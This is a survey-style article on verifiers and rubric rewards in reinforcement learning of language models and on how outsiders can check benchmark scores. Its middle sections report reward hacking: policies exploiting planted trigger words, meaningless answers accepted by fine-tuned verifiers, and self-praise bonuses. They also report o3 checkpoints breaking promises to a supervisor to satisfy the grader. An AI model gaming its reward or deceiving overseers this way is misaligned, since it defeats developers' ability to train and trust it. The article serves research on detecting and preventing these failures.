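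A developer who knows the error rates can correct for random errors. Subtracting a (the false positive rate) from each reward and dividing by J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) gives the right reward on average, although a small J magnifies the remaining noise. In GRPO, the developer has to make this correction after comparing each reward with the group, or the comparison cancels it. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points from such corrections with a real rule checker on math. Nobody has shown that the corrections work against errors that the policy can learn to cause.

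### Errors that the policy can cause

The formula for J assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted. Suppose instead that the verifier accepts any answer with a certain feature, such as a particular phrase, and otherwise makes no mistakes. At first, 10 percent of the policy's answers have the feature, and all of those are wrong. The policy solves 20 percent of the problems when it works normally.

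The false acceptance rate starts at 12 percent, so J is 0.88, about the same as for the rule checker on MATH-500. The policy earns an average reward of 0.2 when it works normally and 1 whenever its answer has the feature, so training shifts it toward the feature. By the time half of its answers have the feature, J has fallen to 0.44, assuming the policy still solves 20 percent of the problems when it works normally. Once all of them have it, every answer is wrong but gets full marks. J stays positive for most of this decline, so its sign does not reveal the problem.

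Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effect of grading errors by adding them to a perfect verifier for sums of decimal numbers. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, which both scored about 20 percent at the start and reached about 90 percent when the verifier made no errors.

| Planted error | Usual result |
|---|---|
| Random false acceptances or false rejections | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
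| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Plateau below the normal accuracy |
| Accepts any answer that contains a certain word | Plateau or collapse, depending on the word |

Even the extreme false rejections did not stop the models from learning, because the policy could earn a reward only by being correct. When the verifier rejected English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic.

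The effect of the two planted words depended on what else the model did when it used them. One word usually opened an otherwise ordinary solution, and Gupta and Joshi report that OLMo's accuracy leveled off at 64.3 percent, compared with 85.6 percent without grading errors. The other word tended to appear when the model wrote a program it couldn't run and made up the output, and accuracy fell to 0.6 percent.

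Egashira and colleagues measure this with a feature's conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers with the feature would have earned from a perfect verifier. Suppose half of all answers are correct, so correct answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. If only 30 percent of the answers with the feature are correct, its conditional advantage is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Common features with a negative value tended to cause collapse, while common features with a positive value tended to cause a plateau. Rare features with a negative value mostly disappeared before the policy learned to rely on them.

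A lower initial error rate in the verifier didn't guarantee a better result. In the test where the verifier accepted close answers, Egashira and colleagues removed half of the accepted range, so that it accepted only answers that were too high, or only those that were too low. This verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models trained with it did worse, especially OLMo, probably because they learned to aim consistently too high or too low.

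The errors were planted in a simple arithmetic task, and real verifiers may have several weaknesses at once. Still, the results show that a verifier's error rate on a fixed set of answers can't predict what training will do.

### When the key itself is wrong

A wrong answer key is harmful mainly if the policy tends to make the same mistake. Suppose five of eight answers are correct, two share a common mistake and one contains a different one. If the key contains the common mistake, those two answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, so the policy learns the mistake. If the key contains an answer that matches none of the eight, they all get an advantage of zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

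Most rewards can be correct even when most answer keys are wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that uses the policy's most common answer as the key. At the start of training, 37 percent of the keys were correct, but 92 percent of the rewards were. Most wrong answers didn't match the wrong keys, so the verifier correctly rejected them.

Another study in their survey tested the harmful case by replacing correct keys with the model's own wrong answers. Scores fell by 1.5 points when 10 percent of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. Only rechecking the keys helped. Adjusting for the error rate didn't, even with the true rate, because the errors weren't random. For a developer with limited time, the best keys to check are probably those that contradict a strong model's usual answer, although the model's answer will often be the wrong one.

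### A more accurate verifier and a worse model

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative study of real verifiers. The researchers first tested three rule-based checkers on answers to problems from four math datasets, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. (Two people checked 1,000 of those verdicts and mostly agreed, with a kappa of 0.93.) Over 99 percent of the answers the checkers accepted were correct. The paper reports an average recall of 86 percent, meaning that the checkers accepted 86 percent of correct answers. However, that figure fits only the weakest checker, and the other two averaged 92 to 93 percent.

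Checkers accepted a smaller share of correct answers when the answers came from stronger models or the problems were harder. On the hardest dataset, the weakest checker accepted 78 percent of correct answers. A checker that works well at the start of training may therefore reject more correct answers as the model being trained improves.

To recover those answers, Huang and colleagues built a hybrid verifier. A rule checker grades every answer first, and a small language model then regrades only the ones it rejects. This keeps the rule checker's reliable acceptances, but the model may accept wrong answers that the rule checker rejected. In a static test, hybrids like this accepted about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers, and on most of the datasets over 98 percent of the answers they accepted were correct.

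They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with each verifier. The math scores below average six benchmarks, and the science score is for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions:

| Verifier | Math, first dataset | Math, harder dataset | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rule checker | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Hybrid with an ordinary small model | 57.3 | – | – |
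| Hybrid with Huang's fine-tuned model | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| Hybrid with another team's fine-tuned model | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

The ordinary hybrid raised the score from 55.0 to 57.3 and lengthened training by about a quarter. A good hybrid helped even more on science questions, which makes sense because the rule checker accepted less than half of the correct science answers.

Huang and colleagues expected further gains from training the small model to check answers. Among answers the rule checker had rejected, this training raised the share of correct ones that the model recovered from 49 to 62 percent, and it made the model's acceptances more reliable. But after about 450 rounds of training on the first dataset, the reward from this verifier rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades of the same policy fell. The policy had learned to submit text with no meaningful answer, which the verifier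 accepted. The 55.6 in the table comes from the run's best checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, so it doesn't reflect the later collapse.

Fine-tuning isn't necessarily the cause, since the other team's fine-tuned model gave good results on all three datasets. But the comparison shows that a verifier can be more accurate on ordinary answers and still misgrade unusual ones. Ordinary test sets contain few meaningless answers, so a verifier can score well without learning to reject them.

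Huang and colleagues also tested the verifiers directly, with 13 kinds of deceptive answer to 471 problems. For some kinds, the ordinary small model accepted up to a quarter of the answers, even though the policy hadn't exploited it in training. The researchers suspect the policy wasn't strong enough to find the weakness. If so, a verifier that is safe for training one model may fail with a stronger one.

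Larger models were usually harder to fool, but the most robust verifier was xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning. In a training run on the first dataset, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Verifiers that write out their reasoning may be easier to mislead with deceptive answers, but one successful run doesn't show that skipping the reasoning is always safer.

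### What later work adds

Later studies mostly support both halves of Huang's result. Gupta and Joshi report that a small verifier, which Xu and colleagues built to re-examine a rule checker's rejections, added 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by only 6 percent. In another study they survey, a language model that gave yes-or-no verdicts led to collapse on math problems in 5 of 10 runs, which differed only in their random starting conditions. The other five were fine, so one successful run is weak evidence that a verifier is safe.

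A policy can also exploit a rule-based checker. On a set of logic puzzles, a program checked whether the policy had labeled the examples correctly, but not whether it had found the general rule. The policy learned to list labels instead of finding the rule, and its reward began to diverge from its real performance after about 250 steps.

But some false acceptances do little harm. When Gupta and Joshi trained a model on programming problems with incomplete tests, the training reward was 8.4 points too high, while accuracy on new problems changed by only 0.2. The share of false acceptances didn't grow over 800 steps. They conclude that the policy couldn't turn these errors into a reliable source of reward.

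Better verifiers don't always produce much better models. xVerify is far more accurate than the rule checker Math-Verify, but using it for rewards improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. A better verifier can't help much if the rule checker's errors are mostly harmless false rejections.

### Testing a verifier before and during training

Developers can look for exploitable grading errors before training a model. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) does this with fuzzing, a standard way to test software by feeding it many unusual inputs. Ray grades deliberately altered answers with both the verifier under test and a stricter one. Any answer that only the verifier under test accepts is a possible exploit.

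Ray tried this on simple verifiers with planted bugs. The faulty math verifier accepted 83 percent of the wrong answers. Requiring the answer to appear in a clearly marked place cut that rate to 23 percent, and a tighter numerical comparison cut it to zero. Automated search found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials and within four attempts in all of them.

The method also revealed a possible weakness in Math-Verify, which accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten had the right value somewhere in the text but didn't mark it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of them and still accepted all 40 correct answers. Ray warns that strict checkers can reject valid formats, but that didn't happen in these cases.

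A third tool, which checks structured data, also accepted no wrong answers, but only because it couldn't read any of the inputs. Developers should therefore also test verifiers on correct answers and count how many they accept.

Fuzzing finds only the kinds of error that someone thought to try, and Ray didn't train a language model to see which errors it would exploit. Huang's ordinary small model failed many of the deceptive tests but caused no trouble in training, so failing such tests doesn't prove that training will go wrong. The tests still give a warning, and they take much less compute than a ruined training run.

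During training, the best way to test the verifier is on the policy's own answers. At each checkpoint, Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as a trusted grader to score the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions, then compared those scores with the training reward. If the reward keeps rising while the trusted scores don't, the developer should stop and go back to an earlier checkpoint. The gap between the reward and the trusted scores matters more than the average trusted score, because a model can improve for a while even as it learns to exploit the verifier.

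A trusted verifier can also grade some of the training steps. Egashira and colleagues found that using one on every tenth step was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the feature that fooled the cheaper verifier and combined it with correct answers. If a developer later went back to using only the cheaper verifier, the policy would get no extra reward for being correct.

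## Can a model learn to satisfy a rubric while its answers get worse?

When requests have no answer key, developers often use the rubric score as the training reward, with a language model as the verifier. The older method uses a reward model that gives each response one number without explaining it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) points out that with a rubric, a developer can read why a response scored well and change what training rewards.

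Rubric rewards can fail because the verifier misreads a criterion or because the criteria leave out something that matters. A better verifier helps only with misreading. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth one point each. Nine each require a particular fact, and the tenth requires no false statements. A short, accurate response with three of the facts scores 4 out of 10. A long response with six of the facts and two false statements scores 6, so training would favor the long one even with a perfect verifier.

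### A weak verifier and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested for both kinds of failure. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each subject, one run used a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and another used a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), with all other settings the same.

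A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded responses with the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of the medical verdicts, and the strong verifier agreed on 92 percent.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to get credit. They calculated what share of that new credit, weighted by points, all three panel members rejected:

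| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Much of the initial 39 percent is probably ordinary verifier error. About 10 percent of the weak verifier's medical verdicts were false acceptances, and the untrained model met about 29 percent of the criteria, so roughly a third of its credit was undeserved.

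The clearest sign of exploitation is that the weak verifier's scores kept rising after the panel's stopped. The panel's average score for the medical model trained with the weak verifier rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. On HealthBench, the same model rose from 0.214 to 0.293, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper says a quarter). The model trained with the strong verifier finished at 0.316. By these rubric-based measures, the model trained with the weak verifier was still better than before training.

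The panel can also be wrong. In a separate check against human experts, the strong verifier did about as well as the panel members, so some of the credit the panel rejected may have been deserved.

A model sorted the 53,447 wrongly credited cases by cause. In 36 percent, the response met only part of a criterion, such as advising the user to stop a drug but not to see a doctor when the criterion required both. In 35 percent, the verifier gave credit for something the response only implied or left unsupported, and in 29 percent it accepted something merely related to the required point. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three causes occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. Giving each requirement its own criterion might prevent many of the partial cases, although splitting up rubrics has had mixed results in evaluation.

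### What a strong verifier can't fix

Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare the original model with the medical model trained by the strong verifier, using 500 prompts. When the judges had the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of the prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4 percent. These are their average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7:

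| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. Presence-based criteria, which reward a response for containing a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format, carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while absence-based criteria, which cover errors and unwanted content, carried 8.6 percent. A rubric author can list the facts that belong in an answer about asthma much more easily than all the ways it could mislead someone. Training raised the share of presence-based criteria the model met from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, but the share for absence-based criteria fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

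This is only a correlation, but another experiment changed the reward itself. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewarded responses for covering the rubric and also required each part of a response to be necessary and factually correct. A model trained on coverage alone beat the original model in 10.6 percent of comparisons on medical prompts from the collection that supplied Mahmoud's rubrics. A model trained with the added requirement won 68.0 percent and covered about as much of the rubric. Its responses were also shorter, so part of the improvement may be due to length.

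A better verifier still helps. In Mahmoud's medical runs, the overall rating given without a rubric fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In the science runs, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively.

### Should we trust the judges without a rubric?

The judges without a rubric still had criteria. Their prompt contained definitions of the five qualities in the table, including conciseness, and instructions to count false claims and to score a response with many items and several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. The experiment therefore compared criteria that mostly reward content with criteria that partly penalize length. No physicians or patients compared the answers, so we don't know which model they would have preferred.

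Length probably explains much of the result. The trained model's responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and conciseness ratings fell by far the most. Length could also have lowered the ratings for factual correctness, because that scale is based on the number of errors. A response with one false claim in 20 would get about a 5, while a response with three in 60 would get about a 3, although 5 percent of the claims are false in both. In Mahmoud's data, responses that met more presence-based criteria contained more false claims, but the share of false claims hardly changed. The longer answer could still be worse for a patient, who might act on any one of its false claims.

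The results on HealthBench prompts also point to length. The trained model's responses grew by a factor of only 1.7 on these prompts, and the judges without a rubric preferred the original in 57 percent of the comparisons with a clear winner, compared with 82 percent on the main prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the effects were weaker because HealthBench gives more weight to absence-based criteria. That can't explain this difference, since the model never trained on HealthBench's criteria and these judges didn't see them.

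Length may not be the whole explanation, though. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the decline to the way rubric points add up. A response that misses the main decision can make up the lost points with material the user never asked for. Changing response length didn't affect when quality collapsed, but changing how the points were combined did in medicine and dialogue, and partly in science. Grouping the criteria so that a response had to meet every one in a group recovered a third of the lost quality. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40 percent, which is some evidence for giving the grader discretion over how to weigh the criteria.

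### Changing the rubric

A shortcut is easiest to learn if it earns points at every step, so Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, removed a random part of each rubric from the reward at each training step. They scored all responses to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria to keep the scores comparable. GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy on separate test prompts every 20 steps.

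Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. With the full rubric, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on science prompts peaked near step 200 and then lost 21.5 points by step 600. With half the criteria removed, it lost 16.4 points. Over the last 200 steps, its score averaged 57.4 with dropout and 50.4 without. The medical model did slightly worse with 60 percent of the criteria removed than with the full rubric, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little.

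The medical gains are less certain. The largest was from 23.2 to 26.2, for a 4-billion-parameter model, but a second run with the same settings scored 23.1. The best scores during training were also similar with and without dropout, so a developer who stopped training at the right time would get most of the benefit without it. And since Sonnet 4.6 also graded with rubrics, these results don't show whether dropout helps with qualities that the rubrics leave out.

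Near-duplicate criteria make dropout less effective. If three criteria all reward a clear structure and each has a 50 percent chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5 percent of the time. Removing similar criteria as a block raises that to 50 percent. Block dropout scored higher than ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the 2.8-point gap comes from the comparison with that weak second run. Averaging the two runs of each method reduces the gap to about 0.9 points.

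A developer can also look for omissions in a rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent writes a bad response that meets every criterion, another confirms that the response is bad, and a third revises the rubric to catch the fault. The cycle repeats up to seven times. For example, if a question asks for the capital of France, a rubric that checks only for "Paris" would give full marks to a response that puts Paris in Asia. The revised rubric also checks the location.

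The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics gave the better response a higher score 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for unrepaired ones and 74.0 percent for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 71.7 percent when the agent only described possible faults instead of writing out the bad response.

The researchers then trained three small models on 2,000 user requests. Training with the repaired rubrics gave the best results on 13 of 15 measures, including every measure that corrected for length or style, so longer answers are unlikely to explain the gains. They call this indirect evidence that repairing rubrics reduces exploitation.

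Even a good rubric can become less useful as the model changes during training. Once every response to a prompt meets a criterion, that criterion can't help the training algorithm choose between them. *RARE* (2026) tracked this effect in an experiment with video scripts and then tested revised rubrics. From each of three checkpoints, the researchers trained two copies of the model for 20 more steps, one with the old rubric and one with a revised rubric. The revised rubric led to better scripts all three times.

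Rubric revisions seem to work best when they reflect what the policy currently writes. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), a rubric-writing model improved more when it trained on the current policy's responses, and training on old responses could make it worse. Some systems directly target rubric exploitation. DR Tulu, which trains research agents, writes new criteria during training to reward good behavior and penalize bad behavior, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026).

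As in evaluation, scores from before and after a rubric revision aren't comparable. Shan and Shao also warn that a rubric and a policy that change together can form a feedback loop in which the criteria drift. A developer who updates the rubric should therefore keep a separate, fixed test. *MetaRubric* (2026), which revises criteria in response to the policy's errors, used a panel of three stronger judges and a separate set of prompts.

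### Catching exploitation early

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that requires no second grader. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have it write ten responses, and measure how probable it finds those same responses with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is normally negative and moves toward zero as the policy learns to write what the rubric requires without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so with a weak verifier it did not show that the policy had stopped improving.

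This signal can't reveal what the rubric leaves out. With the strong verifier, the gap kept improving until the last checkpoint, even though the judges without a rubric rated that checkpoint worse than the original model in medicine.

Researchers can also study the problem by planting a flaw in the verifier. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added 0.5 to the reward whenever a response had a certain feature, such as self-praise. They also recorded the score without this bonus, which let them see when the policy began to exploit the bonus.

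The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when the feature already appeared more often in good responses than in bad ones. On instruction-following tasks, it began exploiting a bonus for certain words at step 116 but didn't exploit one for self-praise until step 478. A developer who waits a few hundred steps to check for exploitation could therefore miss its start.

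Here the answers clearly got worse. The model that learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training without the bonus. In the HealthBench run with the same flaw, the model scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 without the bonus. Wang and colleagues are developing an AI agent that searches training logs for the point where exploitation begins.

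### Learning to side with the grader

A policy might also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI call this reward-seeking. It is hard to measure because a reward-seeking model behaves like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that the task required.

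They did this with an early and a late checkpoint from a training run for OpenAI's o3. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The leaders' wishes were always the opposite of the grader's, so the late checkpoint was mostly following the grader's wishes over its developer's. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result.

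The researchers also tested harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 coding evaluations. On average, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The increase was small or uncertain in some evaluations. These checkpoints came from a run without safety training, so the results may not apply to the o3 that people used. The researchers limit their claims to the settings they tested.

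The experiment doesn't show whether graders should have discretion. The invented documents described what the grader rewards, not how much discretion it has, and the researchers didn't compare models trained with graders that had discretion to models trained with graders that didn't. A grader with discretion may have more unwritten preferences for a model to learn, such as for long answers. But a reward-seeking model could also exploit a fixed test that is too easy to pass.

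Training a model to exploit graders seems to make it cater more to a grader's preferences. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that another group had trained to cheat on tests. This training increased the average shift toward the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. If ordinary training has the same effect, an exploitable error from either a fixed test or a judge's own taste could make a model more likely to prioritize the grader's preferences on other tasks too.

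## What can an outsider check, and who may overrule the key?

A developer that distrusts its grader can regrade its model's answers at any time, but outsiders usually see only a published score. They might want to reproduce the score by grading the same outputs again, inspect the reasons for particular verdicts, or contest a verdict. Contesting a verdict requires evidence about the right answer and someone with the authority to change the score.

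What they need depends on how the grader worked:

| | Fixed key | Rubric | Free judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the score | The outputs, the key and the matching program | The outputs, the rubric, and the judge's exact version, prompt and settings | The same judge, which may still change its mind |
| Inspect the reasons | The key's entry and the answer that the program extracted | A verdict on each criterion, with the passage that supports it | Whatever explanation the judge wrote |
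| Contest a verdict | Evidence that the key or the match is wrong | Evidence that a criterion is wrong or that the judge misapplied it | Another grader's opinion |

A score is easiest to reproduce when it comes from a key, but reproducing it doesn't show that it is right. Anyone can reproduce a score from the key that gives NATO 15 members. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes an extreme case, a judge that marks every response as compliant with the rules, and calls it "perfectly reliable and entirely invalid".

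Written reasons are useful if a reader can check them against something. Plausibility isn't enough, since Mistral Small kept writing plausible, specific explanations even when its scores had become useless. NIST, the US standards agency, has a tool that produces reasons that are easier to check (NIST, 2025). Three models read the record of a test run, and each gives a score, a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages, so a reader can check the justification against those messages.

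Most published results don't come with this much information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting, such as the prompt template, was missing for 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and benchmark, all the results came from a single party. When several organizations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5 percent threshold about half the time. The basic settings concern the model under test, so a result could include all of them and still not identify the judge that graded it.

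Berriche and colleagues propose attaching a card to each scored task, because tasks in the same benchmark can use different prompts and scoring rules. The card would include either the program that extracts the answer or the judge's prompt and settings, along with the rule for counting invalid responses. An outsider who has the saved outputs can also score them with a different judge. *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, includes a tool for doing this without rerunning the tested models.

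### Public and withheld keys

Much of the evidence about wrong answer keys exists because outsiders could read the keys. *Jais 3* released its cleaned Arabic benchmarks, the discarded items and the evaluation code. Anyone who disagrees with a removal can put the item back and see how the scores change.

The drawback of publishing a key is that it can end up in the training data of later models, which is called contamination. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends keeping part of a test private as a control. If a model scores 90 percent on the public questions and 75 percent on equally hard private ones, it was probably trained on some of the public ones. ISED thinks the private part has to be large, because developers can also train on new questions generated from the published ones.

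| Arrangement | Who can re-score | Who can find a wrong entry | Contamination risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public key | Anyone | Anyone | High |
| Part of the test withheld | Anyone, for the public part | Anyone, for the public part | High for the public part |
| Key withheld, outside reviewers admitted | The owner and the reviewers | The owner and the reviewers | Lower |
| Key withheld, no outside access | The owner | The owner | Lower |

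Outside reviewers solve part of the trust problem. ISED suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developer of the tested model. A trusted body could read the withheld key and rule on disputes, but far fewer people would look for mistakes than if the key were public.

In its AI Technology Evaluation, launched in July 2026, NIST withholds the test data from models until they are tested, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Participation is voluntary, and NIST supplies common data, metrics and scoring (Defense One, 2026). The first tests cover image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. A developer who doubts a verdict would presumably have to ask NIST to recheck it.

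A developer that hosts its own model can see a test's questions even if the test's owner withholds the answer key, because every test run sends the questions to the developer's servers. An expert could then work out the answers, so the owner needs the developer to agree not to keep the questions.

The owner of a secret key could also change it without outsiders knowing. To guard against this, the owner can publish a hash of the key file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. When the owner retires the test and releases the key, outsiders can check its hash against the published one to confirm that the key is the original.

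### What official guidance asks for

NIST released a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2) on January 30, 2026. The agency took comments until March 31 and, as of early December, doesn't appear to have published a final version. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the aim is "voluntary adoption", so no evaluator has to follow the draft.

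Several provisions of the NIST AI 800-2 draft would help outsiders. Practice 2.1.2 covers documenting the test's settings. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes Practice 3.2 as saying that evaluators should "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". Practice 3.2 also includes releasing transcripts, which NIST classes as an emerging practice. Item-level results matter most for contesting a score, because an average of 83 percent doesn't show which answers failed.

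In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance asks NIST to say more about graders. It warns that a provider can retire the judge model and break the evaluation, and it asks for a documented plan to replace the model. When the Alliance tested how models recommend homes, people reading the raw data found invented content and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed.

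An international network of AI measurement bodies has given more detailed advice. Its ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, and it completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). These are the main provisions on graders and keys in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*:

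- **Same grader for every model.** "Evaluation of outputs should always be comparable", which means using the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders.
- **Human checks.** Evaluators should ensure that a judge's outputs are "validated against human judgements on a representative sample".
- **Records.** They should keep full logs, including "judge logs (logs of the LLM-as-a-judge assessing the evaluated model's outputs)". They should also record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and the scoring configuration.
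- **Version numbers.** They should label versions of an evaluation with a consistent scheme, "such as semantic versioning".
- **Private keys.** "Contamination risk can be reduced by keeping benchmarks questions and/or answers private."

This is also advice rather than law. A footnote cites a stricter text, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires evaluations to be reproducible, but signing that code is voluntary for developers.

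The network asks evaluators to keep judge logs, which help an outsider only if the evaluator shares them. ISED goes further by asking evaluators to publish the judge's prompt and model version, the rubric for any human graders, and how far people audited the automated scores.

Neither the network nor ISED explains how to overrule a wrong key. The network's closest guidance is that evaluators should document problems, decide whether to re-run the affected part, and record any fixes.

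### Correcting a judge's pass rate

A hand-checked sample can also correct a judge's overall pass rate. Suppose a judge passes 60 percent of a model's 1,000 answers. On a sample, people find that it accepts 95 percent of the answers that deserve credit and 30 percent of those that don't. Its pass rate combines both groups:

observed rate = true rate × true-acceptance rate + (1 − true rate) × false-acceptance rate

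Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows:

true rate = (observed rate − false-acceptance rate) / (true-acceptance rate − false-acceptance rate)

= (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) ≈ 0.46

So about 462 of the 1,000 answers deserve credit. The judge passes roughly 438 of those and wrongly passes 162 of the other 538, which makes 600. The formula can't show which answers were wrongly passed, so it can correct the model's score but not individual verdicts. It also assumes that the judge accepts good answers more often than bad ones, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out.

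The 46 percent is uncertain partly because the two acceptance rates used to calculate it come from a sample. Suppose people graded 100 more of the model's answers, and the judge had passed 38 of the 40 good ones and 18 of the 60 bad ones. With only 60 bad answers, the real false-acceptance rate could easily be anywhere from 20 to 43 percent, which alone would put the true rate anywhere from 53 down to 33 percent. Including the uncertainty in all three rates gives about 46 percent, plus or minus 12 points. The judge's uncorrected 60 percent would have a margin of only 3 points, but it is a biased estimate of the true rate.

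If those 100 answers were a random sample, the evaluator could also just use the human grades. They give 40 percent, plus or minus 10 points, which is a slightly smaller margin than the correction's. A method called prediction-powered inference combines both sources. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) discusses a version of it that amounts to:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the sample)

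The weight λ is larger when the judge agrees more closely with people. Here it is about 0.58, so the estimate is 0.40 + 0.58 × (0.60 − 0.56) ≈ 0.42, plus or minus 0.08.

The Rogan–Gladen correction can fail completely when one group in the sample is tiny. If people had found only three bad answers and the judge had passed two of them, the false-acceptance rate would be 67 percent and the corrected rate about −24 percent. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had a similar problem when it used a judge to check whether recommended items were in a catalog. For one catalog, the sample contained only three items from outside it, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

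*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to account for the sample's uncertainty. An AI judge decided whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. It had correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers randomly redrew the papers and both accuracy figures 10,000 times, applied the correction each time, and took the confidence interval from the spread of the results.

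They also had to assume that the judge was equally accurate on all 65,704 pairs, although none of the hand-checked pairs had two human-written comments. The same problem arises when an evaluator uses one sample to correct several models' scores. Suppose the judge also passes 60 percent of a second model's answers, but this model's wrong answers are more persuasive, and the judge accepts 45 percent of them. The second model's true rate is then (0.60 − 0.45) / (0.95 − 0.45) = 30 percent. An evaluator who reused the first model's 30 percent false-acceptance rate would report that both models scored 46 percent. Hand-checking some answers from every model is safer.

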